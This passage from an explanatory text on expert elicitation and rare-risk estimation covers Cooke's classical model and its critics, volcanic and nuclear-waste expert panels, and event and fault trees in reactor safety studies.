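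The next best test is cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights with some of the seeds and test them on the rest. In 2017 Colson and Cooke chose to set the weights with 80% of the seeds. For a panel with ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they calculated the weights 45 times, scored each result on the two remaining questions and averaged the scores. The classical model beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels.

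*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 panels with 516 experts. The classical model won in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be less than one in five million.

But the equal-weighted combinations were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43. The classical model performed better overall because its ranges were narrower. That trade-off may suit a planner who needs a usable forecast of fish catches, but it is less attractive for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the extreme outcomes that matter here.

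The classical model's advantage also depended on having a very good expert. Its combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when the best expert's calibration score was lower.

### Skill or luck?

Experts' scores might differ just because some had easier questions or a good day. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the experts' answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, which created a panel of imaginary experts with no consistent skill. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If luck explained the real differences, only two or three of the real panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

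This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others. Equal weights can still be the better choice, though, if ten questions measure those differences poorly. The evidence therefore doesn't refute equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues say it does because equal weighting assumes that experts don't differ.

Cooke and colleagues' own data show how unstable the measurements can be. For a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, they calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but can't confirm the weights in a particular study.

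### The critics

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tested the classical model in 2008 by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and scoring the result on the missing question. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method. The expert whose answers fell 2, 3, 3, 2 has a calibration score of 0.10, which rises to 0.27 if the analyst removes a question she got wrong and falls to 0.06 if he removes one she got right. She therefore has the most influence when the test scores a question she got wrong. The objection seems sound, and it is a reason to prefer tests that hold back several questions at once, though these have the same problem to a lesser degree.

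Two other groups published tests unfavourable to the classical model, and Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, disputed their calculations. One group's scores for the original panels often differed greatly from the published ones. For a panel on space debris, the group had a combined score of 0.000006, compared with 0.25 in Cooke and Goossens. The other group's program chose the cut-off incorrectly, but fixing it didn't always help the classical model. On a panel about Vesuvius, with eight seeds used to set the weights and eight to test them, equal weights still scored higher, by 0.38 to 0.23.

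Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a more basic objection in 2015, arguing that seed questions mainly test how well people express uncertainty. Someone who knows little about volcanoes but is good at setting ranges could outscore a volcanologist whose estimates are closer to the truth but too confident. Bolger and Rowe saw no reason to expect skill at setting ranges to carry over to the target questions. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he saw no reason why it wouldn't carry over.

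The shuffling test partly supports Cooke because it shows that calibration carries over from one seed question to another. Whether it also carries over to the targets depends on how similar they are to the seeds. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which the experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They conclude that seeds should have exactly the same format as the targets.

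Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his co-workers, who also have most of the data. Recent work has mainly examined the scoring. The standard formula assumes that the seed questions are independent, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for when they aren't. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of calibration to 6,864 estimates from 49 panels and found that the measures behave differently, so an expert's standing may depend partly on which one is used.

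Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined the rival approach of averaging experts' single best guesses. The errors in such guesses appear to have a very heavy tail, so the average guess, like the average eruption size, may never stabilize, however many experts take part.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the method to language models, weighting several models' answers by their performance on seed questions. This gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it didn't come first on every measure. Using more seed questions made the weights for each subject more stable.

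### Procedures that rely on discussion

In the classical model a formula combines the judgements, and the experts don't have to agree. Other procedures depend more on discussion.

In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds. After each round, the organisers share these with the whole group, and everyone can revise their estimates, ideally moving towards agreement. Seed questions, which have known answers, are optional. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a version in which experts gave probability distributions. It included 11 seed questions, and every expert was overconfident to some degree.

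In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research a question and answer it privately, discuss the group's answers, and then answer privately again. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) classes this mix of discussion and mathematical aggregation as a hybrid.

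In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts also start with private judgements, but they must then discuss them and agree on a single distribution. A facilitator asks the group what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing all the arguments, so the experts can agree on a distribution that differs from each of their personal views.

US nuclear regulators use the SSHAC procedure, which the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee designed to assess earthquake hazards at nuclear plants. In its more elaborate forms, experts present and challenge data and models in workshops, and the assessors build a distribution meant to represent the views of the whole scientific community. Cooke and Goossens quote guidance that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if few scientists share that expert's view.

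An expert who disagrees with everyone else may therefore get almost no weight under SSHAC but all the weight under the classical model, if she did best on the seed questions. SSHAC measures what the field believes, which is useful to a regulator who has to defend a decision in public, but it doesn't test whether the field is well calibrated.

Discussion helps most when the right answer is obvious once somebody says it, as with a riddle. The right estimate of a risk isn't obvious in that way, and a group may follow its most confident member. But discussion can expose a misread question or a forgotten data set. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to show which of IDEA, SHELF and the classical model works best.

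### Why ten seeds can't test one in a million

A seed question shows only which of the four intervals contained the true answer. It tests the middle 90% of an expert's distribution and how often the true answer falls outside it, but not how far outside. Even the test of the 90% range is rough, because an expert whose ranges contained all ten answers would score 0.55 whether each range really had a 90% or a 99.9% chance of containing the answer.

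Suppose two experts each name a flood level that they think has a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded. The first is right, but the true chance for the second expert's level is one in 1,000. If the second expert makes the same mistake on all ten seed questions, there is still a 99% chance that none of the answers will reveal it. By the rule of three, showing that an expert's one-in-a-million events really are that rare would take three million seed questions without a surprise. The experts on the 49 panels in Cooke and colleagues' analysis gave a total of 6,508 answers to seed questions.

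The classical model also has to fill in the parts of the distribution that experts leave out. It usually spreads the last 5% of an expert's probability evenly between her highest value and the end of the overall range. If the experts' values for a target question run from 100 to 200, a 10% extension ends the range at 210, and the model gives every larger outcome a probability of zero. A one-in-a-million level read from this curve would reflect the analyst's choice of extension rather than any expert's opinion.

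One way around this is to ask experts for the rate itself. An expert might say she is 90% sure an accident happens between once in 10,000 years and once in ten million, which puts the tiny probability in the middle of her range. But the seed questions should then be about rare events with measured rates, and there are few of those. An expert who is well calibrated about rainfall or fish catches may be poorly calibrated about rates that nobody has observed.

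For a one-off event, such as a particular war, even the range is hard to interpret. A rate could be measured with enough time, but a single event either happens or doesn't, so no observation could show that its probability was between 1% and 5%. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking experts for upper and lower bounds, because doing so may prompt them to think harder, but would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They describe this benefit as plausible but insufficiently tested.

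### When to trust experts on accidents

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, asked when expert judgements of major accident risk are valid. They looked for reasons why experts might forecast better than other people. An expert might have information that others lack, understand how accidents happen, or be good at forecasting in general.

Information about past cases helps only if there are enough similar cases, and major accidents are too rare for that. Experts on rare accidents also seldom learn whether their estimates were right, so they don't improve with experience as weather forecasters do. Some safety standards set failure rates so low that nobody could ever demonstrate them, so an expert who estimates such a rate will never get feedback. Even insurance underwriters, who regularly worked with data on death rates, judged those rates only slightly better than lay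 people did.

Forecasting tournaments have identified people with general forecasting skill. But such people can be identified only by their track records, and Rae and Alexander point out that rare disasters don't provide enough of a record. The classical model tries to solve this problem with seed questions, which works only if skill at answering them carries over to forecasting the disaster.

Rae and Alexander consider understanding of the mechanism the best reason to listen to experts. An engineer who knows the load on a beam and the strength of its steel can predict whether it will break, even if no beam like it has ever failed. They conclude that experts plausibly deserve special trust where the causes are local and well understood. They would also average several experts' estimates, since the error of the average is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates. But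 they found no evidence that complicated ways of combining judgements do better than a simple average.

Their conclusion about averaging concerns something different from the classical model's 42 wins out of 49, although the two are hard to reconcile at first. Hanea and Nane note that equal weights often do well for a single best estimate, and that performance weights do better for a range. Neither finding comes from forecasts of rare catastrophes.

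Rae and Alexander think experts on such risks should spend more effort describing how an accident could happen and how good the evidence is, and less on producing a number. How much experts can contribute also varies within a single problem. Climate scientists can use physics to estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but physics doesn't help them as much in predicting how governments will respond.

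## Expert panels on volcanoes, nuclear waste and ice sheets

In 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to shake and blast out steam. One group of scientists, led by Haroun Tazieff, judged that no major eruption was coming. Others thought one was possible and advised evacuation because more than 70,000 people would be in danger. The authorities remembered the 1902 eruption on neighbouring Martinique, which killed as many as 29,000 people, and evacuated the population. The evacuation lasted three months and cost several hundred million dollars, according to Sparks and Aspinall in *Volcanic Activity*, but no magma reached the surface.

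The scientists had quarrelled in public, and the recriminations afterwards damaged the whole field's credibility. Tazieff was right about the eruption, but Sparks and Aspinall think the cautious group better understood how little anyone knew. In 2007, experts meeting in Bristol re-examined the observations from 1976. *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis* reports that such observations were generally weak evidence about the state of the volcano, and would have been in 1976. If so, nobody had grounds for a confident forecast in either direction.

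With Guadeloupe in mind, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo suggested in 1994 that volcanologists use the classical model in the next crisis, which came soon afterward. The model would weight each scientist's opinion by how well they answered seed questions.

### Forecasting during an eruption

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British island in the Caribbean, began erupting after 400 years of quiet. Scientists on the island disagreed widely about what it would do, and were the first to use a formal elicitation procedure in a volcanic emergency. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that the seed questions were written hastily in the first weeks. One was what share of volcano deaths worldwide is due to pyroclastic flows, the avalanches of hot gas and ash that were the main danger on Montserrat.

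Over the next decade, more than 70 scientists and technicians answered the seed questions. Each person answered semi-confidentially, so local technicians and junior scientists could disagree with prominent visitors, and their views counted if they scored well.

The highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall found that he could make the weights more acceptable to the people relying on the results by running the calibration test as if there had been only a third as many seed questions. This reduced the ratio to 27 to 1. It also widened the panel's combined ranges, because experts with extreme views kept more of their influence. Aspinall considers the wider ranges a more cautious estimate of the scientists' uncertainty.

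On 25 June 1997, pyroclastic flows on Montserrat killed 19 people inside the zone officials had closed. That December, scientists met in Antigua to assess the danger over the next six months. *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998) combined their probabilities with a count of who lived where, and ran 10,000 simulations. It estimated a 90% chance of no further deaths and a 1% to 1.5% chance of ten or more. Strictly enforcing the closed zone would cut the chance of any deaths from around 10% to less than 0.5%.

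Three weeks after the Antigua meeting, a debris avalanche set off very large pyroclastic flows that destroyed a wide area southwest of the volcano, as the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Scientific Report 81* (1998) describes. Nobody died then or in the rest of the six months. This fits a 90% forecast, but it would also fit one of 60% or 99%. The forecast was also meant to persuade people to stay out of danger, and if it succeeded, it changed the outcome it was predicting.

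### Scoring 110 forecasts

A single forecast can't be tested, but the Montserrat panel made many. It usually met every six months, and from 2003 it was called the Scientific Advisory Committee. At each meeting it typically estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 possible developments over the next year, such as a large explosion or a major collapse of the lava dome. The forecasts expired early if something significant happened, because the conditions they were based on had changed.

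A typical question for the committee was how likely it was that the next significant development within a year would be the return of flowing lava. One of the committee's answers was 34%, with a range of 6% to 66% (Aspinall 2013, *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*).

To check the forecasts, the committee used the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The skill score compares this with the score of a simple reference forecast:

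skill = 1 − (Brier score of the panel) / (Brier score of the reference).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a positive skill means the panel did better than the reference. Of the 110 forecasts, 84 had positive skill, including 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life. However, Aspinall notes that some of the 14 failures in that group were important.

Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, conclude that the experts clearly beat an "uninformed" forecast. They add that no event had surprised the scientists or gone beyond the range of scenarios they had considered. This is a better record than most expert panels have, but a count of positive scores is a weak test of small probabilities. Suppose the reference forecast for a large explosion is 20% and no explosion happens. A panel that said 10% gets a positive score, and so does one that said 0.1%. Finding out which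 was closer would require collecting many forecasts of about 10% and checking whether about one in ten of the events happened. Aspinall and Wadge were also assessing a process they had taken part in.

Forecasts of common events can be tested fairly quickly. The lava dome at Soufrière Hills stopped growing in February 2010, and in November 2025 the committee still described renewed lava as a longer-term possibility, according to Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025). If the chance of new lava had been 34% every year, the probability of fifteen years without any would have been 0.66^15, or about 0.2%, so fifteen such years would be enough to discredit a panel that had given that forecast every year. The committee reassessed the volcano at each meeting, so this calculation doesn't test its actual forecasts.

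The effect on public safety is harder to measure. Aspinall and Wadge can link few official decisions, if any, to specific advice from the committee. But they report that several pyroclastic flows came closer to populated areas than before and could easily have killed people if officials hadn't restricted access. As of 2014, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

Other volcano panels have considered eruptions with few precedents. At Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of La Réunion, the observatory had recorded 81 eruptions inside an uninhabited caldera since 1979 but only two outside it. In *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (2022), Tadini, Harris and colleagues asked 28 experts from nine countries to imagine lava breaking out in a populated area. The experts met online in April 2021 and estimated, for example, how long the lava would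 take to reach certain places. They expected such an eruption to differ greatly from those of recent decades.

Only a real eruption outside the caldera could test those answers. Twelve have occurred since 1708, about one every 26 years, and few of them would closely match the imagined eruption.

The procedure is also becoming easier to run. *Software-driven structured expert judgment* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates much of the work. The paper demonstrates the program on a study of Kolumbo, an underwater volcano near Greece, with 20 seed questions and 64 target questions.

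### Ten experts and a nuclear waste store

Yucca Mountain in Nevada was the US government's proposed site for storing highly radioactive waste about 300 metres underground. About 80,000 years ago, a small volcano erupted roughly 20 kilometres to the south. If a sheet of rising magma, called a dike, cut through the storage site, an eruption could carry waste to the surface in its ash. Magma could also damage the containers, allowing groundwater to carry waste away later.

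In 1995 and 1996 the Department of Energy had ten experts estimate how often a dike would hit the store. The basic calculation in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1996) is simple:

yearly frequency = (N/T) × (a/A).

N is the number of volcanic events in a region over the past T years, and A is the region's area. The target area a is somewhat larger than the store because a dike that starts nearby can still reach the store. In an example from the report, 13 events in 3.2 million years give about 4.1 events per million years. If the region covers 10,000 square kilometres and the target area covers 10, one event in a thousand hits the store, so the frequency is 4.1 in a billion per year.

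Geologists can disagree about every one of these inputs. Should the count go back 3 million years or 10 million? Is a large volcanic centre one event or several? A logic tree handles such questions by giving each possible answer a branch and a weight. Its branches are rival assumptions, only one of which can be right, whereas the branches of an event tree are things that might happen. The report's example has three questions with two answers each, which makes eight paths:

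| Years counted | Region (km²) | Events | Weight of path | Hits per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 10,000 | 13 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 3.2 million | 10,000 | 12 | 0.24 | 3.8 |
| 3.2 million | 5,000 | 11 | 0.16 | 6.9 |
| 3.2 million | 5,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 20 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 15 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 16 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
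| 10 million | 5,000 | 12 | 0.04 | 2.4 |

The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. The first path has 0.8 for the shorter period, 0.6 for the larger region and 0.5 for the higher count, so its weight is 0.24. Multiplying each result by its weight and adding the products gives a mean of 4.4 in a billion per year. The eight results also show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

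The experts' real trees had thousands of branches. They covered the length and direction of dikes, the number of volcanoes hidden under sediment, and whether future eruptions would stay close to past ones. Some experts divided the map into zones with different eruption rates, so their estimates depended heavily on which side of a boundary the waste store was on.

The experts' mean estimates ranged from 1.6 to 33 in a billion per year, a factor of about 20. Wendell Duffield's was the lowest because he relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and expected future ones to stay in Crater Flat, a basin next to the mountain. The organisers gave all ten experts equal weight. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives the combined mean as 15 in a billion, or 1 in 67 million per year, with a 90% range of 0.54 to 49 in a billion. Later documents quote the mean as 16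 or 17 in a billion. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* says the full distribution runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion. At the original mean of 15 in a billion per year, the chance over the 10,000 years the analysis covered is about 1 in 6,700.

Disagreement between the experts accounted for only about a third of the variance. The rest was uncertainty that individual experts expressed, and the largest part of it came from estimating a rate from so few eruptions. The analysts also simulated 1,000 other panels by drawing experts at random from the original ten, and concluded that repeating the whole study would not change the result significantly. But all ten experts had seen the same data, so the simulation couldn't show what would happen if the data changed.

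### Looking for buried volcanoes

New data came in 1999 from an aircraft survey of magnetism across the region. Volcanic rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field even when the rock is buried under sediment, and the survey found about 20 anomalies that might be buried volcanoes. The experts had allowed for some hidden volcanoes. George Walker's tree, for example, included the possibility of four hidden events for every one observed. But Perry, Cogbill and colleagues reported in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data* that fairly young volcanoes buried east of the mountain could raise the hazard tenfold. That would mean about 150 in a billion per year, three times the top of the panel's 90% range.

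The Department of Energy reconvened the panel in 2004 and paid for a more detailed helicopter survey, which found 33 anomalies. Some might only be broken layers of older volcanic rock. Perry and colleagues predicted that the anomalies to the east would be Miocene basalt, which is more than five million years old and so has little relevance to the current eruption rate. A programme to drill ten of the anomalies began in 2005.

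The prediction was right. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried basalt was Miocene. The youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 kilometres south of the mountain. The drilling showed that all the volcanic activity since the Miocene had been to the south and west.

The experts were less certain after this. Their new 90% range ran from about 0.6 to 100 in a billion per year. The top of the range had doubled, while the bottom had hardly moved. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly, because the new distribution had more weight at both ends and the mean is more sensitive to very high values. Drilling had settled one question, but the experts had since started to consider a wider variety of models for where and when volcanoes form, and more complicated arrangements of dikes.

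The 1996 analysts expected a new study to give a similar result, and it did for the mean but not for the upper end. By the panel's later judgement, the original range was too narrow. The agreement between the two means is also weaker evidence than it would be from a different panel, because the Department of Energy had brought back the same one.

### Estimates from outside the panel

Coleman and Marsh (2007), in *Reduced Likelihood of Volcanic Disruption of a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain*, started with 29 events from the past 5.3 million years. Fifteen of these were anomalies that earlier researchers had assumed to be young volcanoes, and drilling removed seven of the anomalies from the count. The remaining 22 events gave a frequency of 42 in a billion per year. An earlier estimate of 54 in a billion per year used only volcanoes from the past 1.8 million years. Drilling didn't affect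 that estimate because none of the buried basalt was that young.

An even simpler check uses the mountain's own geological record. Geologists have found no sign that magma has cut through the site in the last 13 million years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13 million, or about 230 in a billion, per year.

| Source | Chances in a billion per year |
|---|---|
| Expert panel, 1996 | 15 (90% range 0.54–49) |
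| Expert panel, 2008 | Slightly higher mean (90% range 0.6–100) |
| Coleman and Marsh, 22 events | 42 |
| Coleman and Marsh, past 1.8 million years | 54 (upper bound 97) |
| Rule of three, no dike in 13 million years | Below 230 |

Coleman and Marsh's estimates are roughly three times the 1996 mean. One is just inside the 1996 range and the other just outside it, but both are well within the 2008 range. Coleman and Marsh thought the true figure might be lower than their estimates, because rising magma tends to follow existing faults and the waste would be stored away from the major ones.

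Some researchers had claimed a much higher frequency, of one in a million per year. At that rate, we would expect 13 dikes through the site in 13 million years, with about a 2 in a million chance of none. Coleman and Marsh rejected the claim for a different reason, that it implied more volcanoes in the surrounding area than geologists have found. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* (2008) also found general agreement on a range of 1 to 100 in a billion per year, and said that higher rates conflict with the volcanic record of the past five million years. But Coleman and Marsh were two of the report's four writers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

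All these estimates also depend on largely the same few volcanoes. The agreement between the estimates makes a large arithmetic error unlikely, but it doesn't show that 15 in a billion is right. If the future differs from the past five million years in a way nobody has thought of, every estimate in the table could be wrong.

### Ice sheets

Scientists can measure the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica but don't know how fast they might collapse. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used the classical model to combine experts' estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. For 2°C of warming, the combined median was 26 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 centimetres. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 centimetres.

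As at Yucca Mountain, more research had made the experts less certain. Bamber and colleagues found that the experts' uncertainty had grown since the previous major climate assessment in 2013, mainly about how the ice would flow and break up. This was also the panel whose weights changed so much when Cooke and colleagues left out a few seed questions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used the results only for projections it labelled low confidence.

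Satellites measure ice loss every year, so researchers can compare the median with observations long before 2100. The upper end is harder to check because it depends on parts of the ice sheet becoming unstable, which could happen late in the century after decades of modest melting.

### What made the panels checkable

Experts can go badly wrong even when they are scored on seed questions, as a medical panel showed. Around 2010, some researchers believed that a virus called XMRV was infecting people, and health officials wanted to know whether it threatened the blood supply. In a study that Aspinall describes, an international group answered 15 usable seed questions and then estimated how many people carried the virus. The weighted estimate for the United States was 1 in 279, with a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500, and the group considered its figures reasonable. Researchers later traced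 the positive tests to laboratory contamination. Asking the experts how common the infection was had assumed that it existed, and neither the seed questions nor the wide ranges could correct that assumption.

New laboratory work could overturn the XMRV estimate because it depended on a testable claim. The Yucca Mountain estimate also depended on testable claims. The experts had calculated a yearly frequency of 15 in a billion, which nobody will ever observe directly, from the number, age and position of volcanoes, and the logic trees recorded how each of these affected the answer. Perry and colleagues could therefore calculate in advance that young volcanoes to the east would raise the hazard tenfold, and drilling could show whether they were there. If the ten experts had only named a probability, the magnetic survey would have given them reason to worry but no way to tell how much to change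 the number.

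## Event trees, fault trees and near misses

By 1975 the kinds of reactor used in US power stations had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without any of their fuel melting. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% a year on the probability of a meltdown at each reactor, which is too loose to help anyone decide whether to build a hundred of them. But pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. If a meltdown requires several of these parts to fail together, engineers can estimate its probability from those rates.

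An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, showing the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes.

### Following an eruption step by step

Volcanologists draw event trees when a volcano becomes restless. *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) uses the example of Juan, an imaginary resident of a town 10 kilometres north of a volcano that has begun to shake. It estimates his chance of dying in a pyroclastic flow from a moderately explosive eruption.

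| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Rising magma is causing the unrest | 0.5 |
| The magma erupts | 0.5 |
| The eruption is moderately explosive (VEI 3) | 0.15 |
| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 0.9 |
| The flow heads north | 0.3 |
| It travels far enough to reach the town | 0.2 |
| Juan is still there | 0.5 |
| The flow kills him | 0.95 |

Multiplying the eight numbers gives about 1 in 1,000, similar to the yearly risk of death in a dangerous job such as logging. Juan's total risk is higher, because eruptions of other sizes, mudflows or falling ash could also kill him.

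The probabilities come from very different evidence. The volcano had erupted eight times in 400 years, or 2% a year, and had gone through another eight episodes of magmatic unrest without erupting. Half of the 16 episodes therefore ended in an eruption, so an eruption is 25 times as likely during magmatic unrest as in an average year. The chance that a flow reaches the town comes from how far past flows travelled at volcanoes worldwide. The chance that Juan is still there is a guess about whether a warning would reach him in time.

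The University of South Florida's *Bayesian Belief Networks* objects that such trees reverse cause and effect, since rising magma causes unrest. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, because a conditional probability doesn't have to follow the direction of cause. But someone who reads the tree as a chain of causes could misinterpret the monitoring data.

Between November 2013 and October 2014, US and Indonesian scientists built six event trees for Sinabung, an erupting volcano in Sumatra. *Construction of probabilistic event trees for eruption forecasting at Sinabung volcano, Indonesia* (Wright, Pallister and colleagues, 2019) compares these forecasts with what happened. The outcomes rated most likely, including those for eruption size and how far the flows would travel, mostly occurred, but so did some rated unlikely. On 10 January 2014 the scientists gave the total collapse of the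 lava dome a 19% chance, and it collapsed the same day. They gave a small sideways blast a 1% chance, and one followed on 1 February. Each tree had dozens of branches, so a few unlikely outcomes should occur, and six trees are too few to tell whether they occurred more often than forecast.

In May 2014 two groups of scientists separately filled in the same event tree. They disagreed most about the size of future eruptions, because one group classed the current eruptions as 1 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index and the other classed them as 2.

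### How small errors multiply

Suppose a tree has six steps, as some models of AI catastrophe do. If a forecaster gives each step a probability of 0.5, the probability of all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If she gives each step 0.8, it is 26%. When there is little evidence, 0.5 and 0.8 can both seem reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of 17.

Errors affect the final answer much less if they are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. If each step is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 in a random direction, the final answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3. Newhall and Hoblitt's formula for combining uncertainties assumes this kind of independence. But a cautious forecaster is likely to be cautious at every step. When Newhall and Hoblitt deliberately biased their own estimates up or down, the results changed by more than a factor of ten.

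Adding steps can also lower the estimate, because each one multiplies it by a probability of at most 1. Splitting one step into three, for example, will reduce it unless the forecaster raises the individual probabilities to compensate. Newhall and Hoblitt warn that unnecessary branches can make important outcomes look less likely than they are.

### Working backwards from a failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used both kinds of diagram in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people on the project over three years. In a simplified example from the study, a large cooling pipe breaks. The event tree then branches on whether each of four things works: the electricity supply, the emergency cooling, the system that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment building. Each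 can work or fail, which gives 16 paths, but none of the other systems can operate without electricity, so about half of the paths are eliminated.

Fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree. The safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current to switch them on, so they fail if either is missing. When either of two unlikely failures would disable a system, engineers add their probabilities. If each supply has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.002.

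The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators are both down. When both failures are necessary, engineers multiply their probabilities. If the grid had a 0.02 chance of being down and the generators a 0.05 chance of not working, the chance of losing alternating current would be 0.001. The analysts continued down the tree until they reached parts with a record of failures. For most of these parts, they borrowed data from coal-fired power stations and chemical plants because reactors had too short a history. Many of the failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100.

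The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for a hundred reactors. In 1957, before fault trees, the US government had relied on a poll of experts to put the chance of a more severe accident, in which the containment also failed, at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

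### Backups that fail together

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent or the later probability accounts for the earlier failure. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once because of one event, such as a flood, a manufacturing defect or a technician making the same mistake on every pump.

Suppose a backup generator fails to start one time in 100, and 5% of those failures have a cause that disables every generator in the building.

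| Number of generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

With three generators, ignoring the shared causes makes the estimate 500 times too low. Adding the third generator improves safety very little, although it would make the system 100 times safer if failures were independent.

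Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and spent much of its effort looking for shared causes. But some shared causes are hard to foresee or fall outside the model. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut off outside power, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) points out that the standard models treated each reactor separately, so they neglected the effects of a disaster that hits a whole site.

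Analysts can also leave out a way for the accident to happen. The *Reactor Safety Study* acknowledged that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but thought a missing one was unlikely to change the total risk much. A later NRC assessment of five plants described several problems that engineers had not fully recognised in 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps and unexpected links between systems. It also described new ways to stop an accident after it had begun, so omissions can also make a risk estimate too high. The assessment advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, partly because of what the models might leave out.

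Critics thought the models had more basic omissions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the models assumed that plants always followed safety rules and had no design faults, although plants reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems every year.

### Reactor estimates and real accidents

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired an official review of the *Reactor Safety Study*. He said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. An analysis for the power industry, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, was more favourable. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, and that any understatement was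 by a factor of less than four. It also found the error ranges much too narrow.

By 2012 the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Sornette and colleagues count three accidents with core damage in that time: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. That rate is four to six times the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been between 1% and 4%.

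However, the study covered only US reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. A hundred US reactors running for 40 years would have an 18% chance of at least one core melt at the rate the study estimated, so Three Mile Island alone is weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

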